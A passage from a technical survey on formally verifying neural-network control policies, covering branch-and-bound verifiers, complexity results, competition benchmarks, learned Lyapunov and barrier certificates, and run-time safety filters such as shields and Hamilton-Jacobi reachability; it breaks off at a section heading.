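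1. It looks for a counterexample. Starting from many inputs in the box, it follows the gradient towards lower values of F. If it finds an input where F is not positive, the requirement is false and the search ends.
2. It computes a lower limit on F over the whole box. If the limit is positive, the proof is complete.
3. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and bounds F on each half. It drops the pieces where the limit is positive and keeps cutting the others, looking for counterexamples as it goes.

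The third step ends when no pieces remain, when a counterexample turns up, or when time runs out. If time runs out, the result is "unknown", meaning the policy may or may not be safe.

The choice of cut matters a lot. If the lower bound on a piece is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + b, the verifier usually cuts the axis with the largest product of |aᵢ| and the piece's width along that axis. With coefficients of 0.1 and 3 and widths of 2 and 0.5, the products are 0.2 and 1.5, so the verifier cuts the second axis even though the piece is narrower along it. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

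This takes far less computation than the uniform grid with which Berkenkamp and colleagues certified their pendulum, because large pieces are enough wherever F is clearly positive. The number of pieces can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving every axis once produces 4 pieces for the pendulum's two state variables, 1,024 for ten inputs and 35 trillion for the race car's 45.

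For networks with many inputs, α,β-CROWN can instead split on a hidden unit, treating positive and negative inputs to the unit as separate cases. The unit is linear in each case. The number of cases can double with every unit whose input can change sign over the box. In the verifier's name, α stands for the adjustable slopes of the lower lines, and β stands for the multipliers that bring the case conditions into the bound. This β is unrelated to a GP's confidence multiplier.

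A yes-or-no result also doesn't show how much of the input set is unsafe. Some methods try to map the whole unsafe region, which can guide retraining or the design of a backup. Marzari and colleagues compare several of them on a network that advises pilots to climb or descend. An exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate one found 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds.

### What the complexity results imply

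The doubling of cases reflects a real difficulty. In 2017 Katz and colleagues showed that finding an unsafe input for a ReLU network is NP-complete when linear inequalities describe both the allowed inputs and the unsafe outputs. Schilling and Zimmermann report in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) that Sälzer and Lange later repaired some details of the proof. NP-completeness means that a proposed unsafe input is easy to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the complementary problem, proving that no unsafe input exists, remains hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

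A sum of absolute values is enough to make the problem hard. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives an example based on Max-Cut, an NP-hard problem. In Max-Cut, some pairs of points are joined by lines, and the goal is to divide the points into two groups so that as many lines as possible run from one group to the other. Suppose each point i has a number xᵢ between 0 and 1, and a network adds up |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all the lines. The network's largest possible output equals the largest number of lines that a division can cut, because any one xᵢ can always be moved to 0 or 1 without lowering the sum.

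For a triangle, the answer is 2, since no division cuts all three lines. Interval bounds give 6 and linear bounds give 3. The bound becomes exact once the verifier has split the problem into cases according to which end of each line has the larger number. A triangle needs at most eight cases, but the number of possible cases doubles with each additional line.

Verification also gets harder as the number of inputs grows. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that simple enumeration is essentially the best possible method in terms of how running time grows with input dimension. A layer of 100 ReLU units can divide a three-dimensional input space into at most about 167,000 linear pieces, which a computer can check one by one. With twelve inputs, the maximum is about 10¹⁵.

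All these results are worst-case. Unless P = NP, no verifier is fast on every network, but a particular trained policy may still be easy to verify. Soltanalian shows that small random changes to the weights do not remove this worst-case hardness. Under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no exact verifier can have a reasonable expected running time for every original network, even after random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 is added to every weight. This theorem is still about the worst-case original network and makes no claim about typical trained networks.

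Exact verification may not always be possible for networks with smooth units such as the sigmoid and tanh, because these units involve exponentials. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that exact verification with these units is equivalent to Tarski's exponential function problem, which asks whether an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers built from arithmetic and exponentials, and which is still unsolved. *Verisig* (2018) proved that an algorithm for exact verification exists for networks with one hidden layer, and for deeper ones if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true.

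In practice a small error is usually acceptable, and allowing for one removes the doubt. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) cites a proof that, with an error tolerance, the problem is NP-complete for any Lipschitz-continuous unit. Computers also round their numbers. Verifying the rounded network is PSPACE-complete when the requirement refers to individual bits, a result that *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) attributes to Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer. Researchers generally believe PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

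### Single decisions: VNN-COMP

The best evidence on how hard verification is in practice comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Eight teams entered and one withdrew. α,β-CROWN came first and settled 2,575 of the 2,699 questions in the regular track, or about 95%.

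The ACAS Xu benchmark, in use since 2017, consists of 45 networks that advise an aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision, each with five inputs and 300 units. Verifying its 186 properties originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2025 three tools settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. Even problems from a hard class can be easy at moderate size. Three tools also solved all 100 questions in a benchmark built by turning logic puzzles, a standard NP-complete problem, with up to 100 variables into networks.

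The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 questions about an image classifier with 138 million weights, although some allowed only a single pixel to change. It settled 62.5% of the questions about two small vision transformers, which each have fewer than 80,000 weights but use more complicated operations. The size of the input set and how the units behave over it often matter more than the number of weights.

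Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites networks so that more of their units can change sign, without changing the output. On a mix of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN settled 77.7% of the verification questions, and the next best tool settled 35%. An engineer who can choose between equivalent networks should therefore prefer one with few units that can change sign.

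A proof also depends on the verifier being free of bugs. One benchmark contains 50 properties with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so "verified" is always the wrong answer. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 of the properties as verified, and another tool, CORA, reported 18 as verified. Because of rounding, Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that violated a requirement on one type of hardware but not on another. They want verifiers to eventually output proofs that a separate program can check.

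Most of these questions concern one decision. These verifiers can also check the decrease condition of a Lyapunov function at every state in a region if the formula F includes both the policy and the dynamics.

### Following the closed loop

A policy can pass a check on each individual decision and still cause an accident. Suppose a car is required to brake whenever an obstacle is within 10 metres, and a verifier has proved that its policy always does so. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, the car needs 25 metres to stop. If it starts braking only at 10 metres, it hits the obstacle even though the policy followed the rule. The 10-metre threshold was too short, and the check could not reveal this because it did not include the car's motion.

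*Reachability analysis* accounts for how the system moves under the policy. It starts with a set of initial states and bounds the actions that the policy can output there. From these states and actions, it computes a set that contains every possible next state, then repeats the calculation from that set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for every step the calculation covers.

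Each computed set of states is usually larger than the true one, and the excess can grow quickly. Suppose the system is x′ = x + u and the policy is u = −0.5x, which halves x at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, the action lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the two intervals puts the next state between −1.5 and 1.5, because interval addition ignores the dependence of u on x. After ten steps, the computed range is about ±58, while the true range is about ±0.001.

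Linear bounds on the policy prevent this. If a verifier shows that u is always within 0.05 of −0.5x, each step halves the computed range and adds 0.05 on each side, so the range shrinks from ±1 towards ±0.1. Planned corrections had the same effect on the ellipsoids of SafeMPC.

The shape of the sets causes further errors. If the dynamics rotate a square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright square that contains the result is 1.4 times as wide. After eight such steps, the computed set is 16 times as wide as the true one, which has only rotated. A larger set also allows more ReLU inputs to change sign, which loosens the bounds on the policy and makes the next set even larger. Tools therefore use more flexible shapes than boxes, or split the initial set into small parts and follow each separately.

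Policies with memory are even harder to verify. A recurrent network carries an internal state from step to step, and a verifier has to consider every state that some real history could produce. Marzari and colleagues note that standard methods also include states that no history could produce, which can lead to false counterexamples or overly cautious results.

Without a time limit, no algorithm can decide in general whether a system controlled by a neural network will reach a target state. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this for dynamics that just copy the action into the next state. They build a ReLU network with three inputs and six hidden layers that runs a small program. The state holds the current line number and two counters, and each pass through the network executes one line. The system reaches the target state exactly when the program stops, and no algorithm can decide for every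 such program whether it stops.

This construction uses counters that can grow without limit, but the speed of a real machine is bounded. The theorem also does not rule out success in particular cases. If an engineer finds an invariant set with no unsafe states, that proves a system starting inside it will stay safe forever. For some classes of dynamics, including those of an adaptive cruise control, Schilling and Zimmermann show that a search will eventually find any violation that exists, although it may run forever if the system is safe. If the dynamics are piecewise linear, a fixed number of closed-loop steps is equivalent to one larger ReLU network, so a complete verifier can in principle decide whether those steps are safe.

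### Closed loops within reach: ARCH-COMP

ARCH-COMP, another annual competition, has a category for closed loops with neural network policies. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) performed on 12 benchmarks. CROWN-Reach combines the linear bounds of α,β-CROWN with a separate method for the dynamics. The table shows seven of the benchmarks. A control step is the time between consecutive decisions of the policy.

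| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers of the policy | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 layers of 20 units | 50 in 5 s | All four tools proved it safe, in at most 3.2 s |
| Simple car | 4 | 1 layer of 500 | 50 in 10 s | Three tools proved that it reaches its goal, in 7 to 11 s |
| Rotating body | 6 | 3 layers of 64 | 30 in 3 s | Three tools proved it safe, in 3 to 7 s |
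| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 30 in 6 s | Two tools proved it safe, in 2 and 7 minutes |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | 50 in 5 s | CORA succeeded in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes; JuliaReach did not |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 in 40 s | No tool succeeded |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | Fewer than 1,000 units in total | 500 in 10 s | CORA succeeded for a smaller initial set only |

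No policy in the competition has more than 1,000 units or 12 inputs. The number of state variables does not by itself explain which benchmarks are hard, since two tools succeeded on the quadrotor, which has twelve, and none succeeded on the spacecraft, which has four. The controller that balances a pole on a cart makes 500 decisions in ten seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that errors build up over so many repetitions.

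For the spacecraft, they blame the safety rule, which allows higher speeds further from the target. The initial set also makes the proof harder, because its fastest and closest states are only about 0.007 metres per second below the limit, so even a slight overestimate of the speed makes the proof fail. Simulations suggest that the policy is safe, and JuliaReach could prove it when the range of initial speeds in each direction was halved.

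Many of the successful proofs cover only a small range of initial states. For the rotating body, each of the six variables starts in a range only 0.01 wide. It would take 10¹² proofs with sets of that size to cover a range 1 wide in every variable. The quadrotor starts from a wider range, ±0.4 in each position and velocity, and CROWN-Reach had to divide it into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach could handle only a range of ±0.004.

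Violations are often easier to establish than safety, because one bad run is enough to prove a violation. Three tools took 2 to 7 seconds to show that an airplane model with twelve state variables breaks its limits. In a benchmark with nine small networks that advise a pilot, the aircraft descends towards another about 130 feet below and must stay more than 100 feet away from it. If the pilot always responds with the middle of the permitted accelerations, the aircraft stays clear when its initial descent rate is 19.5 or 22.5 feet per second, but not when it is 25.5 or 28.5. At 28.5, no policy could have passed, because even the strongest permitted upward acceleration cannot prevent a violation from the nearest initial position.

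The way a policy is trained can make it much easier to verify. The navigation benchmark includes two policies with the same architecture, one trained on single states and the other on sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. JuliaReach could verify only the second.

Small differences in the model can also reverse a result. Three tools proved that a pendulum policy meets its requirement if it updates the torque every 0.05 seconds. The same policy fails in immrax, which models it as reacting continuously. A proof therefore applies only if the real controller has the same timing as the model.

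Progress in this competition has been slow recently. In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) tested five tools on the same 12 benchmarks. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the four returning tools in 2026 settled essentially the same questions as before, though JuliaReach was much faster on several of them.

All 12 benchmarks provide equations for the dynamics. If the dynamics are learned from data, each computed set must also grow by the model's error bound, and ensembles of neural networks have no proven error bound.

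The policies trained in the experiments from earlier sections range from well within these limits to far beyond them. The pendulum policy of Berkenkamp and colleagues, with two inputs and 64 hidden units, is smaller than most ARCH-COMP networks. The race car's policy has 45 inputs, almost four times as many as any policy in ARCH-COMP. ActSafe's policies for simulated robots with cameras have 750,000 weights, about 11 times as many as the docking policy, which no tool could verify over 40 steps.

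## Learned Lyapunov and barrier functions

Reachability analysis follows a closed loop for a fixed number of steps. A Lyapunov function covers all future time with a check of a single step, but someone has to find the function first. Energy works for the pendulum. For systems without such a formula, a neural network can serve as the Lyapunov function. The network v maps a state to a number, and training adjusts its weights, usually together with those of the policy, until v decreases along the paths the system takes. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) credits Chang and colleagues with popularising this joint training.

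Training removes violations of the Lyapunov or barrier condition only at the states it samples. A verifier must then prove that the trained networks satisfy the condition at every state in a region.

### A condition that fits in a box

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN work on boxes, whereas the set of states with v(x) < c usually has a curved edge. Requiring v to fall everywhere in a box around that set is too strict, because the corners of the box may lie outside the region of attraction. Li and colleagues therefore give the verifier a choice. For every state x in the box, with next state x′, at least one of these must hold:

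- v(x) ≥ c
- v(x′) ≤ (1 − κ) v(x), and x′ is still in the box

Here κ is the fraction by which v must fall at each step. If v is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, the states in the box with v(x) < c form a region of attraction. From any such state, the system moves to a state that is still in the box and has a lower v, so the same argument applies at the next step. With κ = 0.1, v drops below 1% of its starting value after 44 steps. The next state must stay in the box because the conditions have been checked only there.

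The verifier must also confirm that v is positive away from the target, unless the network's design ensures it. For a target at 0, one such design sets v(x) = ½‖φ(x) − φ(0)‖², where φ is a network that always maps different states to different outputs. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses architectures with built-in positivity, which leaves fewer conditions to verify.

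Close to the target, v and its decrease are tiny, and numerical bounds are rarely tight enough to separate them from zero. Many proofs therefore leave out a small neighbourhood and show only that the system enters it and stays nearby. Others cover the neighbourhood separately. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) trains a controller to hold an iron ball at a set height, a system with three state variables. The proof uses the stability of the linear approximation near the target and dReal, an older general-purpose solver for nonlinear formulas, everywhere else.

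In continuous time, the condition is on the rate of change of v, which is the gradient of v multiplied by the rate of change of the state. This is harder to verify because the linear bounds that verifiers use are loose for products of two varying quantities.

### Barrier functions

Convergence to a target is more than safety requires. A *barrier function* b proves only that the system never leaves a chosen set. It is zero or positive on that set and negative at every unsafe state. Write ḃ(x, u) for the rate at which b changes when the system takes action u in state x. In continuous time, the condition is

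ḃ(x, π(x)) ≥ −α b(x) wherever b(x) ≥ 0

for some fixed α > 0. The value of b may fall, but only slowly when it is near zero, and at zero it cannot fall at all. Suppose a robot can set its own speed directly and b is its distance from a wall in metres. With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 5 metres per second from 5 metres away, but only at 0.1 metres per second from 10 centimetres away.

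A *control barrier function* does not refer to a particular policy. It requires only that some permitted action satisfies the inequality in each state:

max over permitted u of ḃ(x, u) ≥ −α b(x) wherever b(x) ≥ 0

If the action enters the dynamics linearly, as a motor's torque does, the maximum lies at a corner of the set of permitted actions, so a verifier only has to check the corners. A control barrier function shows only that staying safe is possible, so the policy, or a safety filter at run time, still has to choose a suitable action.

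Distance alone is not a control barrier function for the car from the previous section, whose brakes reduce its speed s by 8 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second and one metre from an obstacle, no permitted action prevents a collision. The function

b = distance − s²/16

does work, because s²/16 is the car's stopping distance. Under full braking, the distance and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so b stays constant. For more complicated machines such a formula is hard to derive, which is why people train networks for this purpose too.

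### Training against counterexamples

The usual training method is a loop called *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*:

1. Start with a rough policy and certificate, for example from the linear approximation at the target.
2. Train both networks on sampled states. The loss at each state is the amount by which the condition fails there, or zero if it holds.
3. Search for counterexamples by gradient, as α,β-CROWN does before it attempts a proof. Add any that turn up to the training data and retrain.
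4. When the search finds nothing, run the verifier on the whole box. If it finds a counterexample, return to training.

In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) start with a policy trained by deep RL or by imitating a conventional controller, then fine-tune it on counterexamples.

The loss needs another term because the networks could otherwise satisfy the condition only on a region too small to be useful. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) require the certified set to lie entirely inside the box, so c cannot exceed the lowest value of v on the box's edge. They train v to be high and nearly constant along the edge so that the set fills more of the box.

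The loop can also produce networks that satisfy the condition but are very hard to verify. Suppose the condition is F(x) > 0 and the true minimum of F on some piece of the box is 0.2, but the verifier's lower bound there is −0.3. The piece contains no counterexample to train on, so the verifier must keep splitting it.

*Certified training* uses the verifier's bound as the training objective. In this example the loss is 0.3, and training continues until the bound is positive. The linear bounds come from ordinary arithmetic on the weights, so their gradient can be calculated in the same way as that of a network's output. The algorithm keeps a list of pieces that together cover the box, and splits those whose bounds stay negative. It can still add counterexamples to the loss. Li and colleagues report that for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, certified training can yield a model that takes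 a fifth of the time to verify.

### Larger regions through Zubov's theorem

The counterexample loop also depends on a good start. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, add a first stage based on a theorem by Zubov, which describes a function W whose values reveal the exact region of attraction. One version is

W(x) = tanh(a · total)

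where "total" is the system's distance from the target, raised to a fixed power and added up over the whole run from x, and a is a positive constant. If the run converges fast enough for the total to be finite, W is below 1. If the system never settles, the total is infinite and W is 1. W is therefore zero at the target and approaches 1 at the edge of the region of attraction.

To compute W without simulating every run to the end, the method simulates a very short stretch, sometimes only 0.01 seconds, and uses the network's own estimate for the rest, much as RL does with a value function. The estimate also guides the choice of training states. For a pole on a cart, the final region filled less than 1% of the training box, so random sampling would have produced almost no states inside it. The method therefore draws one batch from inside the current estimate of the region and another from states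 where the network's output is close to 1. It also enlarges the box to include the furthest states that converging runs pass through.

The second stage is the usual counterexample loop. Both stages mattered in tests on the cart-pole and planar quadrotor. The counterexample loop alone produced no controller that passed even a check on simulated runs. The first stage alone produced controllers that passed, but a search found violations of the Lyapunov condition.

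### Proofs, searches and simulations

The two-stage paper reports results for systems with two to twelve state variables, but the strength of the evidence varies. The table compares these results with those of Wei and colleagues, who also work in continuous time. The times from Wei and colleagues are for the decrease condition and a two-layer certificate network. The networks, regions and torque limits differ between the studies, so the times show only rough orders of magnitude.

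| System | State variables | Two-stage method (2025) | Wei and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Proved in 4 s | Proved in 0.7 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | Proved in 21 hours | Proved in 13 s |
| Planar (2D) quadrotor | 6 | No counterexample found; proof only that one set is invariant, in 58 hours | Proved in 8 minutes |
| SCARA robot arm | 8 | Not tested | Proved in 9.5 hours |
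| Full (3D) quadrotor | 12 | Counterexamples remained; simulated runs converged | Not tested |

For the planar quadrotor, the two-stage proof covers only a thin shell of states where v lies between 0.2 and 0.20001. Since v falls throughout the shell, the system can never cross it outwards, which makes the set with v ≤ 0.2 invariant. But the proof does not show that the system approaches its target inside that set. The paper also reports an average region of attraction about 150,000 times larger than the best earlier method achieved for this quadrotor. The evidence for this larger region is a gradient search that found no counterexample, which is not a proof.

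The evidence for the full quadrotor is weaker still. Longer searches often found states that violate the Lyapunov condition, so the trained function is not a valid certificate. Li and colleagues then simulated more than a million runs from sampled states in the region, and all converged. If the starting states were independent random draws, the failure rate for similar draws is below about 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. The simulations do not rule out small groups of starting states from which the quadrotor crashes.

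Wei and colleagues got further partly by limiting how steep their networks can be. The limit on v barely restricts the choice of v, because multiplying a Lyapunov function by a small positive number leaves it valid. These limits also let them bound the curvature of v. With that bound, halving the width of a small box cuts the main error by about a factor of four instead of two, so the verifier needs fewer boxes. In the same tests, dReal could not verify the decrease condition for the planar quadrotor within six hours or for the robot arm within twelve. α,β-CROWN verified it for the pendulum but failed with errors on the other five systems.

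The new method's running time still rises steeply with dimension. It grew 38-fold from four to six variables and 68-fold from six to eight. If it grew 50-fold with every two further variables, a twelve-variable system would take almost three years.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) extends linear bounds to the gradient of a network that represents a barrier function, and divides the state space into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. The method verified six networks on a graphics card with only 6 GB of memory. The largest had hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, or about 66,000 weights, and took 145 seconds. Two smaller networks, each with two layers of 64 units, took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, compared with 635 and 1,820 seconds using dReal.

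The slowest of the six proofs took 36 minutes, although its network also had just two layers of 64 units. That proof required about 3 million regions, compared with 9,142 for the largest network. Proof time thus depended more on the number of regions than on the number of weights. Most of the benchmarks the paper describes have only two state variables, although the pole on a cart has four.

### Certificates built from small parts

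Some large systems consist of many similar parts, such as a line of vehicles in which each reacts mainly to its neighbours. A single certificate for 100 vehicles with three state variables each would need 300 inputs. Zhou, Wu and Yang instead give each part its own Lyapunov function, which depends only on that part's state, and limit how strongly the parts can disturb one another.

Take two vehicles whose certificates satisfy

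v̇₁ ≤ −2v₁ + 0.5v₂

v̇₂ ≤ 0.5v₁ − 2v₂

Adding the inequalities shows that v₁ + v₂ falls at a rate of at least 1.5 times its current value, so both vehicles converge. If the influence were 3 instead of 0.5, the sum could grow and the argument would fail. For larger systems, the coefficients form a matrix, and the proof requires the linear system defined by this matrix to be stable. Each inequality involves only one vehicle and its neighbours, so with two neighbours the verifier handles nine state variables at a time instead of 300. Zhou and colleagues use the same idea for barrier functions that prevent collisions, and they test the method in simulations of robot teams and vehicle platoons.

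Certificates for small systems can also apply to larger ones with the same structure. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) gives conditions under which a verified network of parts stays verified after a separately verified group is added. An algorithm uses such results to reduce a large system to the smallest network that still needs checking. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026) extends this reuse of certificates to systems with delays.

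This approach works best when the parts interact weakly. The joints of a single robot arm often interact strongly, because moving one joint accelerates the others. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) also notes that building certificates from parts still requires precise knowledge of the dynamics, which is often unavailable.

### Model error as a disturbance

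Most of the proofs in this section assume that an engineer's equations describe the real machine exactly. Replacing the equations with a neural network trained on data does not solve this problem. Vertovec and colleagues note that their method can also bound such a network, but the proof would then apply to the network rather than to the machine.

One remedy is to treat the gap between model and machine as a disturbance. Suppose that the true rate of change of the state differs from the model's by at most ε(x) in state x. This error can raise the rate of change of v by at most the steepness of v at x times ε(x). The certificate is therefore valid for the real machine wherever

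(rate of change of v under the model) + ‖∇v(x)‖ ε(x) < 0

where ∇v is the gradient of v. Wei and colleagues train and verify their certificates with a condition of this form. In their pendulum test, the disturbance was friction plus an oscillating torque of 0.1 newton metres. The certified region filled 72 to 75% of the box, compared with 23% for a standard linear controller and 29% for an earlier neural method. The proof shows that the pendulum ends up near its upright position, but not that it comes to rest there.

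Wei and colleagues point out that a GP's error bound could supply ε. If the GP predicts a single rate of change, then ε(x) = βσ(x, π(x)). With several state variables, ε is β times the square root of the sum of the variances of their predicted rates. The certificate then holds with the same probability as the error bound. This is close to the 2017 method of Berkenkamp and colleagues, which also added a multiple of βσ to the predicted value of v. Wei and colleagues do not address how to obtain such a bound, so finding a valid β remains difficult.

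A model error reduces the certified region from both sides, as a system with one state variable shows:

dx/dt = −x + x³ + error

Take v = ½x². Without the error, v falls whenever x is between −1 and 1 but not zero. With an error of up to ε, v is certain to fall only where

ε < |x| − |x|³

Suppose that σ is 0.02 everywhere. With the customary β = 2, ε is 0.04, so the system can start anywhere up to 0.98 from the target and will end up within about 0.04 of it. With the proven multiplier of 17.2 from the earlier example, ε is 0.344. The certified starting region then extends only 0.72 from the target, and the system is guaranteed only to end up within about 0.42 of it. The right-hand side of the inequality never exceeds 0.385, so with this multiplier the certified region disappears if σ rises above about 0.022.

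A better certificate would not help in this example, because a constant error of 0.344 would drive the system away from a starting point of 0.73, and from closer starting points the system could settle at 0.42. For a stronger guarantee, the engineer needs either more data, which reduces σ, or a policy that corrects deviations more strongly.

The loss is smaller if the model is known to be exact at the target. Let K_x and K_u limit how fast the model error changes with the state and the action, and let L_π be the policy's Lipschitz constant. Wei and colleagues then use

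ε(x) = (K_x + K_u L_π) ‖x‖

If the bracket equals 0.3 in the one-variable example, the certified region reaches 0.84 and the system converges to zero. But an engineer would have to know K_x and K_u. A steep policy also makes the bound worse. With K_u = 0.01, a policy with L_π = 10 adds 0.1 to the bracket, and one with L_π = 1,000 adds 10, which leaves no certified region.

In discrete time, Li and colleagues treat the disturbance as an additional input to the verifier, which checks all combinations of state and disturbance. If the disturbance can raise v by at most ν in one step, the system stays in the set with v ≤ c as long as ν ≤ κc. With κ = 0.1 and c = 1, the disturbance may raise v by up to 0.1 per step. A separate disturbance for each state variable doubles the number of inputs, from six to twelve for a system with six variables. The continuous-time formula avoids the extra inputs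 because it already includes the worst disturbance, though a verifier would still have to bound the GP's σ over every box.

*Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* describes earlier work in which a neural network learned the unknown dynamics and Lipschitz bounds extended the stability proof to the true system. Such a proof needs a proven bound ε on the model's error, which a deep ensemble does not provide.

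## Correcting unsafe actions at run time

The proofs so far cover the policy network and do not scale to large networks. A *safety filter* sits between the policy and the machine, checks each proposed action, and replaces any that could lead to an unsafe state. The proof has to cover only the filter and its fallback, so the policy can be a network of any size and can change during training. SafeMPC's return plans and SOOPER's cautious policy work roughly like this.

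The check has to look ahead, because an action can make a collision unavoidable long before it happens. Some filters compute in advance which states are recoverable, while others simulate a recovery from the current state at every step.

### Shields for finite models

If a system has finitely many states and actions, a computer can work out exactly which states are recoverable. It starts with all states that are not themselves unsafe and deletes every state from which no action is sure to lead to a remaining state. It repeats this until no more states can be deleted. Every remaining state then has at least one action that is sure to keep the system within the remaining states. The filter, known here as a *shield*, blocks every action that is not sure to do so.

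Suppose a car drives along a road divided into cells. Its speed is the number of cells it moves per step, from 0 to 3, and it can change speed by one before each move. At speed 2 with no free cells ahead, it must crash, because it still moves one cell after braking. The first pass deletes this state. The second pass deletes speed 3 with two free cells, because braking leads to the state just deleted and holding speed leads to a crash. The third pass finds nothing to delete. At speed 2 with three free cells, the shield lets the car brake or hold its speed but not accelerate.

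According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields to RL in 2018, and later work extended them to systems with random transitions. A shield's guarantee is exact for the finite model it is built from, whatever the policy. But a robot with twelve state variables and 100 values for each would have 10²⁴ states, and the model would also have to include every move the real robot can make for the guarantee to apply to it.

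### Safety as a game against the disturbance

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the recoverable states of a continuous system. Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues (2014), in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, combined it with a GP, and Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, developed the method further. They write the dynamics as

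dx/dt = f(x, u, d(x))

where f is known and d, the disturbance, covers everything the model leaves out. The engineer knows only that d(x) lies in some set D(x).

Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest unsafe state, counted as negative inside the unsafe set. The safety value V(x) is the smallest l the system will ever reach from x if the controller always takes the best action and the disturbance is always the worst one in D. It satisfies

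min{ l(x) − V(x), max over u, min over d of ∇V(x) · f(x, u, d) } = 0

At each state, either the current distance is the smallest the system will reach, or the best action against the worst disturbance keeps V constant. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the largest set in which the controller can keep the system safe under every disturbance in D. The filter therefore lets the learned policy act where V is positive and elsewhere applies the action that maximises V's worst-case rate of change.

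For the braking car from the previous sections, suppose a slippery road can reduce the deceleration from 8 to 6 metres per second every second. The worst-case stopping distance at speed s is s²/12, so V = distance − s²/12. At 20 metres per second, the filter brakes when the obstacle is 33 metres away, instead of 25 metres on a dry road. A wider disturbance set shrinks the safe set, where the policy can act freely, and Akametalu and colleagues point out that the safe set can even become empty.

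A GP model of d narrows D as data arrive. Akametalu and colleagues set D(x) to the GP's prediction plus or minus two or three standard deviations, for 95.5% or 99.7% confidence. As with the customary β = 2, these percentages are not the probability that D(x) contains d at every x.

The method can tolerate some errors in D because every set V(x) ≥ c, with c ≥ 0, is invariant. The system can leave such a set only by crossing its boundary, so the safe action keeps the system inside as long as D contains the true disturbance along that boundary, even if D is wrong elsewhere.

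Akametalu and colleagues use this to respond when the model is failing. They measure the disturbance continuously and compute how far it lies inside D, on a scale from 1 at the centre to 0 at the edge. If D runs from −1 to 1, a measured disturbance of 0.8 scores 0.2. When the score falls below a threshold, the filter raises the limit at which it intervenes from zero to the current value of V. For example, if a car's brakes prove weaker than expected when V = 5 metres, the filter will from then on keep a margin of 5 metres if it can. This preserves safety if D contains the true disturbance everywhere on the boundary of at least one set between the old limit and the new one.

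Fisac and colleagues tested the method on a real quadrotor, which never crashed while learning to follow a vertical path near the ground. When they switched on a fan the quadrotor had not encountered before, the filter detected the mismatch and kept the quadrotor out of the uncertain region. Without the online check, the same disturbance could make the quadrotor hit the ground even under the robust safety policy.

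The grid is again the obstacle, because standard solvers compute V at points throughout the state space. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge this problem, model the quadrotor as a simple point mass, and cite methods that split weakly connected systems into smaller ones. Learning adds more computation, because each update of D requires a new V. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) describes recomputing the whole safe set online as infeasible for most realistic systems.

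A neural network can approximate V without a grid. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) surveys methods that learn it by RL. Without a disturbance, V satisfies

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(x′) }

where x′ is the next state, so an algorithm can improve its estimate at one state from its estimate at the next, as with an ordinary value function. But the learned V comes without an error bound. If the network overestimates V by a metre, the car brakes a metre too late. A proof would require verifying the network over all states, just as for a learned barrier function.

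### Checking only the current state

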